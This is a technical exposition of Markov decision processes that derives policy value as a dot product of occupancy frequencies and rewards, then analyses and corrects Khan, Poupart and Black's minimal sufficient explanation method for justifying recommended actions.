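# Explaining the actions of Markov decision process policies by how often they reach rewarded states

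## Markov decision processes and the value of a policy as a dot product

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Operations researchers had worked with MDPs for decades, as Boutilier noted in a 2000 survey, before ideas from artificial intelligence made them much more widely applicable. People have built MDPs to advise students on which courses to take, to pick the next test when a machine has a fault, and to guide a person with dementia through washing their hands.

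Solving an MDP yields a policy, which gives an action for every state in the model but no reason for choosing it. A student advised to take two particular courses next term learns only that the computer rates that pair above the others. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) proposed to supply the reason by counting visits to rewarded states. Their method can generate the explanation that these two courses take the student to a completed degree about 0.86 times, as often as any other choice. Understanding what this number counts, and why it bears on whether the advice is good, requires some definitions and one short proof.

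### The parts of the model

A small example will serve throughout. A workshop owns one machine, which each morning is either working or broken. A working machine earns a reward of 3 that day. A broken one earns 0, and nobody can repair it. While the machine works, the owner has two possible actions: "maintain", after which it still works the next morning with probability 0.5, and "neglect", after which it still works with probability 0.25. (Maintenance costs nothing here, so the right choice is obvious. That makes it easier to see what the numbers mean.)

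"Working" and "broken" are the states. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ at the next step. It depends only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. This is the Markov property. A modeller can always satisfy it by including the relevant part of the past in the description of the state, as Poupart (2005) explains in *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that measures how desirable it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. Much of the literature calls it utility.

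Two more numbers determine how much future rewards count. The horizon is the number of steps included in the total, and it may be infinite. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a number below 1, gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the workshop values a reward of 3 at 3 if it comes today, 1.5 if it comes tomorrow, and 0.75 if it comes the day after. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the total finite over an infinite horizon.

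A policy $\pi$ gives an action $\pi(s)$ for every state $s$. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the expected sum of the discounted rewards, that is, the average over all the ways chance could play out:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Nobody needs to add up infinitely many terms to find it. The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next, which is Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

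$$V^\pi(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

Each state has one such equation, and together the equations form a linear system. Under the policy of always maintaining the machine, a broken machine earns nothing and stays broken, so $V(\text{broken}) = 0 + 0.5 \times V(\text{broken})$, which gives $V(\text{broken}) = 0$. For a working machine, $V(\text{working}) = 3 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times V(\text{working}) + 0.5 \times 0)$. This simplifies to $0.75 \times V(\text{working}) = 3$, so $V(\text{working}) = 4$.

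To compare actions one needs a slightly different quantity. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected discounted reward of taking an action once and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Neglecting the machine today and maintaining it on every later day has an action value of $3 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 4 = 3.5$, while maintaining it today has an action value of 4. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest action value in every state. The action with the second-highest value, here "neglect", is called the runner-up. Value iteration is a common way to find an optimal policy. It starts from any guess at the state values, replaces each state's value with the largest of its action values, and repeats until the values converge.

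### Why "it maximises expected utility" explains little

Suppose the owner asks why she should maintain the machine. The whole reason for the recommendation is that maintaining it has a value of 4 and the alternative has a value of 3.5, but this comparison is of little use to her.

One problem is that the scale of the values is arbitrary. In his doctoral thesis, *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Khan (2013) restates the standard result that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change the optimal action. Multiplying the workshop's rewards by 10 and adding 7 changes the two action values to 54 and 49, but the advice and the machine stay the same. If the rewards were sums of money, the values would at least have a unit. In most models, as Khan and colleagues point out, rewards only express a preference among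 states, so a student who hears that one pair of courses scores 54 has nothing to compare it with.

Expected utility also depends on probabilities, which are hard to judge too. A student may have a fair sense of how likely she is to pass a course next term. It is harder for her to judge how likely she is to have met all the degree requirements two terms after that, if she follows advice that will itself depend on her grades. The action value averages over all these possible outcomes. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin et al., 2026) states that a value function "collapses future outcomes into a scalar". Two very different futures can therefore have the same value.

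Showing users how the policy was computed would not help much either. Older expert systems such as MYCIN could print the chain of rules that led to a conclusion, and a doctor could read it. Value iteration instead produces a long series of averages and maxima over every state in the model, including states that this user will never be in. Khan reports that designers are hardly better off than users. They adjust one parameter after another until the output looks right, in models that often have hundreds of thousands of states, and still cannot verify that the policy reflects what they wanted.

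### Counting visits

The occupancy frequency of a state is the expected discounted number of visits to it, from a given start, under a given policy. Write $p_t(s)$ for the probability that the process is in state $s$ at step $t$. Then the occupancy frequency is

$$\lambda(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p_t(s)$$

A visit now counts as 1, a visit one step from now as $\gamma$, and a visit two steps from now as $\gamma^2$, each multiplied by the probability of the visit.

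The link to value takes two lines. At step $t$ the expected reward is $\sum_s p_t(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$. So the value of the policy is a sum over time of sums over states, and the order of the two sums can change places:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_s p_t(s)\, r(s, \pi(s)) = \sum_s \left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, p_t(s)\right] r(s, \pi(s)) = \sum_s \lambda(s)\, r(s, \pi(s))$$

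The term in brackets is the state's occupancy frequency. The policy's value is the dot product of these frequencies and the states' rewards, so each state contributes its frequency times its reward. Swapping the infinite sums is valid here because the rewards are bounded and the weights $\gamma^t$ shrink geometrically. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write out the same exchange for any bounded function of states and actions. The same frequencies would therefore also give the expected discounted total of other quantities, such as fuel burnt or complaints received.

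It remains to compute the frequencies without summing over all time. Any visit to a state $s'$ is either the start itself or an arrival from some state $s$ one step earlier. In symbols, $p_t(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, p_{t-1}(s)$ for every $t$ from 1 on. Substitute this into the definition, take out one factor of $\gamma$, renumber the steps, and the infinite sum reappears on the right:

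$$\lambda(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_s P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, \lambda(s)$$

Here $\delta(s', s_0)$ is 1 if $s'$ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. Khan and colleagues use this form. Like Bellman's equation, the occupancy equation is a linear system with one equation per state, and it has exactly one solution for $\gamma$ below 1. Bellman's equation works backward from future rewards and gives the value of every state at once, whereas the occupancy equation follows visits forward from one starting state, so it must be solved again for a different start.

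For the machine under constant maintenance, starting from "working", the equations are

$$\lambda(\text{working}) = 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times \lambda(\text{working})$$
$$\lambda(\text{broken}) = 0.5 \times \left(0.5 \times \lambda(\text{working}) + \lambda(\text{broken})\right)$$

The first gives 4/3, and the second then gives 2/3. The dot product is $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 4$, which agrees with Bellman's equation.

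The two frequencies add up to 2 because the total is always $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\Lambda$ be the total of the frequencies. The transition probabilities out of each state sum to 1, so summing the occupancy equation over all $s'$ gives $\Lambda = 1 + \gamma \Lambda$, and hence $\Lambda = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Without discounting, the equation would be $\Lambda = 1 + \Lambda$, which has no solution because visits accumulate without end over an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon of $h$ steps and no discounting, one runs the recurrence for $h$ steps instead. The total is then $h$, because the process is in exactly one state at each step and so each step adds 1.

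So the visits add up to the same total under every policy, and an action can only move visits from some states to others. The table shows this for the workshop.

| Policy, starting from "working" | Visits to "working" | Visits to "broken" | Total | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain every day | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Neglect today, maintain afterwards | 7/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Neglect every day | 8/7 | 6/7 | 2 | 3.43 |

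Neglecting the machine today moves one sixth of a visit from "working" to "broken". At 3 per visit, that is a loss of 0.5, which is the whole gap between the two action values. The owner now has a reason to maintain the machine, because maintenance leads to more of the working days she wants. For a fixed policy, the visit counts don't depend on the rewards, so they also stay the same when the designer rescales the rewards.

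(The second row works this neatly because the machine's reward depends on the state alone. Where it also depends on the action, the first visit to the starting state has to count at the reward of the action under comparison, and later visits at the reward of the policy's own action.)

The last two rows differ because an action value assumes only one departure from the policy. Khan and colleagues define the comparison policy as taking the alternative action whenever the process is in $s_0$, and they equate its value with the Q-value. The two are equal in course advising, where a student never returns to an earlier state. In the workshop, tomorrow's state can be the same as today's, so the value is 3.43 for the repeated departure and 3.5 for the single one.

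### Discounting as a chance of stopping

The usual economic interpretation of $\gamma$ is about preference. In the lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs*, a decision maker who is indifferent between one dollar today and $s$ dollars tomorrow has a discount factor of $1/s$. This explains discounted money, but a discounted visit to a state is still hard to picture.

The second reading in those notes works better for visits. Suppose that after every step the whole process ends for good with probability $1-\gamma$. The chance that it is still running at step $t$ is then $\gamma^t$, so the expected number of actual, undiscounted visits to $s$ before the end is $\sum_t \gamma^t p_t(s)$. This is the occupancy frequency again. Khan and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why a discounted frequency still represents an expected number of visits. (Their course-advising model looks three terms ahead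 without discounting, so no chance of stopping enters the figure of 0.86.)

In the workshop, imagine that the owner tosses a coin every evening and closes the business for good if it comes up tails. The business is then open for two days on average, and the machine works on 4/3 of them and stands broken on 2/3. (The closing and the breakdown are separate events. A broken machine still uses up open days.)

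How natural this interpretation is depends on where $\gamma$ came from. If the business might close on any evening, 4/3 is a forecast of the number of working days under constant maintenance. If the designer chose $\gamma = 0.5$ only to make the sums converge, 4/3 is not a forecast, because the expected number of working days without closing is 2. A user who took 4/3 at face value would underestimate the life of her machine by a third.

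When there is no discounting and a run can visit a state at most once, the expected number of visits is the probability of reaching that state, so "about 0.86 times" means about an 86% chance. In general, though, a frequency is not a probability and can exceed 1.

The literature uses two conventions for these frequencies. Milosevic and Scherf multiply each one by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1, which for the machine would give 2/3 and 1/3. The scaled frequency of a state is the probability of finding the process there at a time step $t$ drawn from the geometric distribution $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The dot product of the scaled frequencies with the rewards is $1-\gamma$ times the value. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, leave the frequencies unscaled, as Khan and colleagues do. Papers sometimes mix the two conventions. *Expectation Alignment*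 (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives frequencies a range from 0 to 1, but its equations are the unscaled ones, which the workshop's 4/3 satisfies.

### Frequencies as the unknowns of a linear program

So far we have started with a policy and derived the frequencies from it. We can also look for the best frequencies directly, without referring to a policy.

Let $x(s, a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the process is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Not every list of such numbers is possible. Visits to a state must come from somewhere, so for every $s$

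$$\sum_a x(s, a) = \delta(s, s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s', a'} P(s \mid s', a')\, x(s', a')$$

and no $x(s, a)$ may be negative. These are flow constraints, of the kind that govern water in a network of pipes: what leaves a state equals what enters it, with a leak of $1-\gamma$ at every step. The objective is to maximise $\sum_{s,a} x(s, a)\, r(s, a)$, the dot product once more. Both the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, so finding an optimal policy is a linear program, a class of problem for which standard solvers exist.

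In the workshop, $m$ is the number of times the owner maintains a working machine and $n$ is the number of times she neglects one. The flow constraint for "working" is $m + n = 1 + 0.25m + 0.125n$, or $0.75m + 0.875n = 1$. The possible pairs lie on a line segment. At one end she always maintains ($m = 4/3$, $n = 0$), at the other she always neglects ($m = 0$, $n = 8/7$), and in between she mixes the two at random. The total reward is $3(m + n)$, which is 4 at the first end and 3.43 at the other, so the program's solution is to always maintain.

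In the policy given by a solution, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $x(s, a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s, a')$ over all actions $a'$. For a state that is never visited, this ratio is 0 divided by 0, so the program does not determine what to do there, which does no harm as long as the process starts from $s_0$. Apart from such states, frequencies and policies carry the same information, and Oh and Kim use the two terms interchangeably. They also show that this linear program is the dual of the more familiar one, in which the unknowns are the values $V(s)$ and the constraints say that no action may be worth more than the value of its state. The two programs have the same optimum.

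Their own interest was in designers who are unsure of the rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, a designer who has the policy's frequencies can find its value under any new rewards by multiplying each reward by its frequency and adding the products, without solving Bellman's equation again.

These ideas predate 2009. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the linear program to 1960, when d'Epenoux published it for discounted rewards, and de Ghellinck and Manne, separately, for the average reward per step. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne defines his unknowns as the joint probabilities of a state and a decision, which is the same idea without discounting. In his journal article, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, he works through a case of inventory control. He suggests that the method may be an efficient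 alternative to the usual one, and considers the close connection between dynamic programming and linear programming worth knowing about whether or not the method is fast. Derman's 1970 book has a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with additional constraints. State-action frequencies suit such problems because a limit such as "no more than half a visit to this state" is one more linear inequality in $x$, but is hard to state in terms of $V$.

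Khan and colleagues credit the method of evaluating a policy by its occupancy frequencies to their co-author Poupart's 2005 thesis. The thesis deals with a harder kind of model, the partially observable MDP, in which the decision maker sees only uncertain signs of the current state. Poupart searched for good policies of limited size by improving them a piece at a time. He weighted each possible improvement by how often the current policy would visit the states concerned, so that effort went to the states that mattered. He found these weights by solving the occupancy equation above with an extra index for the policy's own memory. Four years later, he and his two co-authors printed occupancy frequencies for students to read.

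### States made of variables

When there are a million states, a list of frequencies, one per state, is too long to be an explanation. The models that Khan and colleagues explain have more structure than the workshop, and the dot product can use that structure.

In a factored MDP, a state is a combination of values of several state variables. For course advising, each course has a variable that holds the student's grade, or a blank if the student has not taken it yet. Three variables with three possible values each (pass, fail, blank) make 27 states, and twenty make about 3.5 billion. A factored model avoids listing these states by specifying the probability of each variable's next value given the action and the few other variables that affect it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of moving to a new state. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1999) argues for this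 kind of structure partly because users without a decision analyst's training cannot be expected to supply a small, well-crafted list of states.

A scenario is the set of all states that share particular values for some of the variables, such as all states with six courses completed. Its occupancy frequency is the sum of the frequencies of its states, which can exceed 1 even if no single state recurs. For example, a student who spends two of three terms with a requirement unmet visits the scenario "requirement unmet" twice, in two different states.

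Rewards can come in parts as well. A reward variable is one of several components that add up to the total reward, and each usually stands for a separate objective: one degree requirement, say, or one stage of washing one's hands. For a reward variable $R$ and one of its possible values $r$, all the states in which $R$ takes the value $r$ form a scenario, $sc_{R=r}$. (Strictly, they may form several, in which case Khan and colleagues add up the frequencies.) Grouping the dot product accordingly gives

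$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_R \sum_r \lambda(sc_{R=r})\, r$$

Suppose the workshop also has a service contract that earns 1 on every day it is in force. Whatever the machine does, the contract carries over to the next day with probability 0.8, and once it lapses it never returns. The expected discounted number of days in force is $1/(1 - 0.5 \times 0.8) = 5/3$, which leaves 1/3 for days without it. Under constant maintenance the total value is $\tfrac{4}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{5}{3} \times 1$, or about 5.67. The frequencies for each reward variable add up to 2 because they divide the same discounted total of days among that variable's values.

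Grouping doesn't reduce the number of terms when there are two such variables, since there are four states and four contributions. With ten two-valued variables, each with its own reward, there are 1,024 states but only 20 contributions. Each contribution corresponds to something the designer thought worth rewarding, so it probably has a name the user would recognise. Twenty statements are still a lot to read before picking next term's courses, and many may not be needed to show that the recommended action is better than the runner-up.

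## Selecting the fewest statements that justify an action

*Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs*, which Khan, Poupart and Black published a year before their 2009 paper, described a program that filled in sentence templates about scenarios with high rewards. The program could produce far too many sentences. In their course-advising model, a student picks two of seven electives in each of three terms and earns rewards for passing six courses and for covering three subject areas. For a student who had not yet taken any electives, the program recommended cs343 and cs448 and explained that this pair has the highest probability, 73.51%, of meeting both requirements. Five other sentences fitted the same recommendation. The designer could also list scenarios that the model doesn't reward but students would welcome, such as having passed two courses. Including these raised the number of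 sentences to more than 450.

Khan and his co-authors ranked the sentences by how convincing they expected them to be. A sentence about several rewards ranked above a sentence about one, and an immediate reward ranked above the same reward later. The ranking did not ensure that the top sentence justified the action, and they did not establish how many sentences would be needed to justify a choice completely.

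Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues avoided the problem by explaining each action with a single variable. Their power plant trainees had to bring an unstable water drum back to a safe state by opening and closing valves. An expert had written explanations for the trainees, each based on one variable, such as the amount of electricity generated. To find this "relevant variable" automatically, the method in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation* changes one variable of the current state at a time and measures how much the value of the state varies. It selects the variable with the largest variation. If several tie, it selects the one whose changes alter the recommended action most often. In ten test cases, this gave the same variable as the expert. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) tested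 the two rules separately on 30 states, and both generally agreed with the expert.

The value rule can pick a variable that the action does not affect, because it measures only how much the state's value depends on each variable. Suppose the workshop's service contract earned 3 a day instead of 1. Losing the contract would lower the value of the state by 5, and a breakdown would lower it by 4. The rule would therefore pick the contract, which neither maintenance nor neglect affects. Khan makes the related objection that such an explanation does not mirror the computation behind the policy, so it may give users some intuition but may not help a designer who is looking for errors.

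### Three templates and a margin

For the 2009 paper, Khan and colleagues replaced the probabilities in their sentences with occupancy frequencies. The 2008 program had computed the chance of ever reaching a scenario, which counts only the first arrival. A frequency counts every visit, so multiplying each scenario's frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the action. This makes it possible to check whether a set of sentences accounts for enough of that value.

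They also cut the templates down to three. Each has slots for the action, the scenario and the frequency $\lambda$.

| Template | Content | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The action is the only one likely to lead to the scenario, about $\lambda$ times, more (or less) often than any other | Its frequency is the highest (or lowest) by a significant margin |
| 2 | The action is likely to lead to the scenario about $\lambda$ times, as often (or as seldom) as any other | Its frequency is the highest (or lowest), but by less than that margin |
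| 3 | The action is likely to lead to the scenario about $\lambda$ times | Neither of the other templates applies |

In their implementation, a frequency is higher by a significant margin if it is at least twice the next highest, though designers can change this threshold for their domain. Template 2 therefore covers everything from an exact tie to a frequency almost double the next highest. A student who reads that two courses lead to a completed degree about 0.86 times, as often as any other choice, can't tell whether the figure for the next best pair is 0.86 or 0.44.

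Readers can infer something from the missing comparison in Template 3. *Explaining Automated Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, a set of lecture slides by Poupart, Khan and Black (2010), includes a screen that recommends cs348 and cs370. The screen lists a 79% chance of completing six electives, as high as for any other pair, and then a 74% chance of covering the three areas, with no comparison. By the rule in the table, some other pair must give a better chance of covering the areas.

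For the same reason, a true statement can support a bad action. Suppose that completing six courses and covering three areas are worth 100 each. Pair A leads to six courses with frequency 0.9 and to three areas with frequency 0.5, so it is worth 140. Pair B's frequencies are 0.6 and 0.7, so it is worth 130. An adviser could truthfully tell a student that B leads to three areas about 0.7 times, more often than A does, and the student would choose the worse pair.

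### When a set of statements is enough

Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if its statements prove that the action is optimal. A minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) is a sufficient explanation with the fewest statements.

To test for sufficiency, they credit the recommended action only with the scenarios that the explanation mentions. For every scenario it leaves out, they assume the lowest reward that the reward variable can take. Number the scenarios $i = 1, 2, \ldots$, one for each value of each reward variable. Let $\lambda_i$ be the frequency of scenario $i$ under the recommended action, $r_i$ its reward, and $r_{\min,i}$ the lowest reward of the same variable. The value of an explanation that mentions the set of scenarios $E$ is

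$$V_{MSE} = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \lambda_i r_{\min,i}$$

and the explanation is sufficient if $V_{MSE}$ is greater than the action value of every other action.

Counting the omitted scenarios as zero would be simpler, but if some rewards are negative, leaving out an action's penalties could make it look better. If all the rewards are well above zero, counting omitted scenarios as zero would undervalue the action, and the explanation would need more statements than necessary.

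For pair A, the statement about courses gives $V_{MSE} = 90$, which is less than B's 130. Adding the statement about areas gives 140, so A needs both. B has no sufficient explanation at all, because $V_{MSE}$ can't exceed the action's own value, and 130 is less than 140. A sufficient explanation also rules out the kind of misuse that B allowed. If another action led to every scenario on the list at least as often as the recommended one, it would be worth at least $V_{MSE}$, and no other action is. (Whether a reader can check this from the printed sentences is a separate matter.)

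The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each reward variable and each of its values, find the scenario in which the variable takes that value. The designer's specification of the rewards already contains this information.
2. Compute the frequency of each scenario under the recommended action. Do the same for the other actions, because the templates compare them.
3. Compute the gain of each scenario, $\lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min,i})$. This is how much $V_{MSE}$ rises when the explanation mentions the scenario.
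4. Sort the scenarios by gain, largest first, and add them one at a time until $V_{MSE}$ exceeds the value of every other action. Only the runner-up needs checking.
5. Put each chosen scenario into the first template that applies.

Step 2, solving the occupancy equation, takes nearly all the time. In the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of states. Khan and colleagues reduce this computation with algebraic decision diagrams, which store states with identical frequencies together. The remaining steps are arithmetic and a sort.

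### An example with one statement

Poupart and colleagues work through a case with the same two requirements, each again worth 100.

| Scenario | Reward | Frequency, best action | Contribution | Frequency, runner-up | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six courses | 100 | 0.67 | 67 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Not six courses | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Three areas | 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.68 | 68 |
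| Not three areas | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Total | | | 162 | | 93 |

(The frequencies for each requirement add up to 1, although the model runs for three terms. The 2008 version pays rewards only at the end of the third term, and the slides evidently count only that moment.)

The lowest reward is 0, so the gains equal the contributions. The largest is 95, for covering three areas. With that statement alone, $V_{MSE}$ is $95 + 0 = 95$, more than 93, so the algorithm stops. The student learns that the recommended courses lead to covering three areas about 0.95 times, as often as any other choice. The explanation leaves out the statement about the six courses, which would not have been sufficient on its own, since 67 is less than 93.

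A small rearrangement makes it easier to see what the algorithm can leave out. If an explanation mentioned every scenario, $V_{MSE}$ would equal the full value $V^*$ of the recommended action, and each omission lowers it by one gain. So an explanation is sufficient exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin E} \lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min,i}) < V^* - Q(s_0, a')$$

where $a'$ is the runner-up. The omitted gains must add up to less than the gap between the two best actions. Here the gap is 69, so the algorithm can omit the 67 for courses but not the 95 for areas.

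The rule does not select for the scenario in which the two actions differ most. Courses account for 42 of the 69 points between the actions, and areas for only 27. But the MSE omits that the best action leads to six courses more than two and a half times as often as the runner-up does, which is probably the more striking fact.

The workshop shows the other side of this. With the service contract at its original 1 a day, maintaining the machine is worth about 5.67 and neglecting it today about 5.17, a gap of 0.5. The gains are 4 for a working machine and 5/3 for a contract in force. Both exceed 0.5, so the algorithm can't omit either, and the owner reads two statements:

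- Maintaining leads to a working machine about 1.33 times, as often as any other action.
- Maintaining leads to a contract in force about 1.67 times, as often as any other action.

The contract is no reason to maintain the machine, since it lasts just as long if she neglects it. The explanation includes the contract because $V_{MSE}$ has to exceed the runner-up's whole value, which includes the same 5/3. Khan and colleagues take a large number of statements as a sign that some other action is nearly as good as the recommended one. This is partly right, but the gap between the two actions matters only relative to the gains. Rewards that every action earns equally make an explanation longer without making the choice any closer.

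### Why the largest gains give the smallest set

The algorithm never uses more statements than necessary, although Khan and colleagues do not prove this. It needs proof because step 4 is a greedy rule, which always takes the largest remaining item and never reconsiders, and such rules often miss the best solution. Suppose some sufficient explanation has $k$ statements. The $k$ largest gains add up to at least as much as the gains of those $k$ statements, so the statements with the $k$ largest gains are also sufficient, and the algorithm stops after at most $k$ statements. This holds for every sufficient explanation, including the smallest.

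Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, prove the same result for programs that sort cases into two classes by adding up scores. They look for the fewest features of a case that guarantee its class whatever the other features are. Each feature's gain is its score minus the worst score it could have had. In their example, a classifier guesses whether a listener is young from which of four radio stations she likes. The gains are 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0, and the chosen features' gains must total more than 12.26. The two largest add up to 12.33, so those two stations are enough to determine the classifier's guess.

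They point out that this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but easy here because every item has the same weight. The MSE depends on the same condition. Suppose a designer counted a long scenario as three statements because it takes longer to read. If the long one had a gain of 11, two short ones had gains of 6 each, and the total had to exceed 10, the greedy rule would take the long one, which counts as three statements, although the two short ones would be enough and count as two.

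"Smallest" means having the fewest statements, which is a stronger condition than having none that can be removed. If the gains are 11, 6 and 5 and the total must exceed 10, the 6 and 5 are sufficient together and neither can be removed, but the 11 is sufficient alone. Khan's thesis therefore changes the name from "minimal" to "minimum" sufficient explanation. There may still be several smallest sets. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), who adapted the MSE to learning agents in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, note this and choose among the sets by taking the largest items first, as Khan and colleagues do.

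A scenario in which a reward variable takes its lowest value has a gain of 0, so the algorithm never has to include it. A variable with $n$ values can therefore add at most $n - 1$ statements. Khan and colleagues give four as the maximum for course advising, which has two reward variables with two values each, but two statements are always enough there unless actions tie. An MSE also never has to mention the worst outcome, even when the action's only purpose is to avoid it, so the workshop owner reads about working days and has to infer the breakdowns.

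### Rescaling the rewards

Rescaling the rewards does not change the best action, and Khan and colleagues wanted the MSE to stay the same too. A designer who sees a different explanation would then know that the model itself has changed.

Replace every value $r$ of every reward variable with $\alpha r + c$, where $\alpha$ is positive. The gain of scenario $i$ becomes

$$\lambda_i \left[(\alpha r_i + c) - (\alpha r_{\min,i} + c)\right] = \alpha \lambda_i (r_i - r_{\min,i})$$

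All the gains change by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The frequencies for each reward variable add up to the same total $H$ under every action. With $K$ reward variables, a value $V$ therefore becomes $\alpha V + cKH$, and the gap between the two best actions becomes $\alpha (V^* - Q(s_0, a'))$. The factor $\alpha$ appears on both sides of the test for sufficiency, so exactly the same explanations pass. If we double the rewards in the course example and add 10, the two values become 344 and 206. The gap is now 138, the omitted gain is 134, and one statement is still enough. (In the 2009 version of the proof, the sum of the frequencies contains a stray $r$. The slides have the line without it.)

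The proof requires $H$ to be the same for every action. If a run can end early, for instance when a robot reaches an exit, adding a constant gives the robot an incentive to stay inside and may change which action is best.

It also requires sorting by gain. The numbered steps in the 2009 paper do this, but an earlier paragraph and the slides describe sorting by contribution, $\lambda_i r_i$. The two orders agree when each variable's lowest reward is 0, but may differ otherwise. For example, suppose one reward variable gives 0 or 5, another gives 9 or 10, and the recommended action reaches the higher value of each 0.9 times and the lower value 0.1 times. Its total value is 14.4. If the runner-up's value is 12, the statement about the 5 is enough, since the omitted gain is only 0.9. Sorting by contribution puts the 10 first, which leaves $V_{MSE}$ at 9.9, so the explanation needs a second statement.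 If the second variable gave 0 or 1 instead, which differs only by a constant, both orders would produce the same single statement.

Even with the right order, adding a reward that the student can never receive can make the explanation longer. Suppose the designer of the course example adds a third value, $-1000$ for expulsion, to the reward variable for courses, and expulsion never happens under any action. The policy, the frequencies and the action values do not change. But the lowest reward for that variable is now $-1000$, so the gain for six courses rises to 737 and the gain for not completing six courses rises from 0 to 330. The gap is still 69. The algorithm can no longer omit any of the three positive gains, so the student now reads three statements, including one that she will fall short of six courses about 0.33 times.

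This could easily happen in practice. The 2008 paper notes that modellers generally mark an unavailable action with a reward of minus infinity. If that counted as the lowest reward, $V_{MSE}$ would be minus infinity whenever the explanation omitted a scenario that the action might reach. A sensible implementation would take the minimum only over rewards that some available action can lead to.

### Ties, a faulty listing and repeated visits

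Three details in the published descriptions need correcting before anyone programs the method from them.

Khan and colleagues state that an MSE exists for every state, because in the worst case it can include every scenario. The claim fails when two actions tie for best, because including every scenario gives $V_{MSE} = V^*$, which equals the other action's value and can't exceed it. Ties can arise easily, for example when two electives are interchangeable for the degree. The 2009 paper uses "greater than" in the definition of the test and in the numbered steps, but "greater than or equal to" in the paragraph about choosing statements. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a shorter account of the method by Khan, Poupart and Black, has the same mismatch.

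If the condition uses "greater than or equal to", a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) always exists, but it shows only that no other action is better. In a tie, the MSE must also include every scenario with a positive gain, because omitting one would break the inequality. It would be more useful to tell the user which actions are equally good and leave those out of the comparison.

The listing in Khan's thesis has two errors. The loop adds one statement at a time and stops when $V_{MSE}$ is less than the value of the runner-up, but it should stop when $V_{MSE}$ is greater. The loop also keeps a running total of $\lambda_i r_{\min,i}$ for the scenarios not yet mentioned. When it adds a statement, it should subtract that scenario's $\lambda_i r_{\min,i}$ from the total, but it subtracts the gain instead.

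In the course example, the two errors together happen to give the correct answer of one statement. The program adds the statement about areas, worth 95, and then subtracts the gain of 95 from a running total of 0, so $V_{MSE}$ is 0. Since 0 is less than 93, the loop stops. For pairs A and B it would also stop after one statement, although A needs two. The listing returns exactly one statement whenever the lowest rewards are 0 and the runner-up has a positive value. Correcting only the stopping test would make the program worse, because $V_{MSE}$ would stay at 0 and never reach 93. The program that Khan and colleagues ran can't have had both errors, since the explanation for cs348 and cs370 has two statements. The numbered steps in the thesis are correct, so a programmer can follow those instead.

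The last correction is to the runner-up's value. Khan and colleagues calculate it for a permanent departure from the policy (3.43 in the workshop), but it should be calculated for a single departure (3.5). A permanent departure is never worth more than a single one, because the recommended action is the best choice in $s_0$ and further departures from it can't raise the value. Using the permanent departure can therefore set the threshold too low, so an explanation may pass when it should fail.

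For example, suppose the service contract earns 0.33 a day, which adds 0.55 to every value. The statement about the working machine alone gives $V_{MSE} = 4$. This is higher than the value of permanent neglect, about 3.98, but lower than the value of a single day of neglect, 4.05. The single day is the correct comparison, so the explanation also needs the statement about the contract.

The frequencies that the templates compare need the same care. To get them for a single departure, count the start once and then follow the recommended policy from wherever the alternative action leads:

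$$\lambda_a(s') = \delta(s', s_0) + \gamma \sum_s P(s \mid s_0, a)\, \lambda^*_s(s')$$

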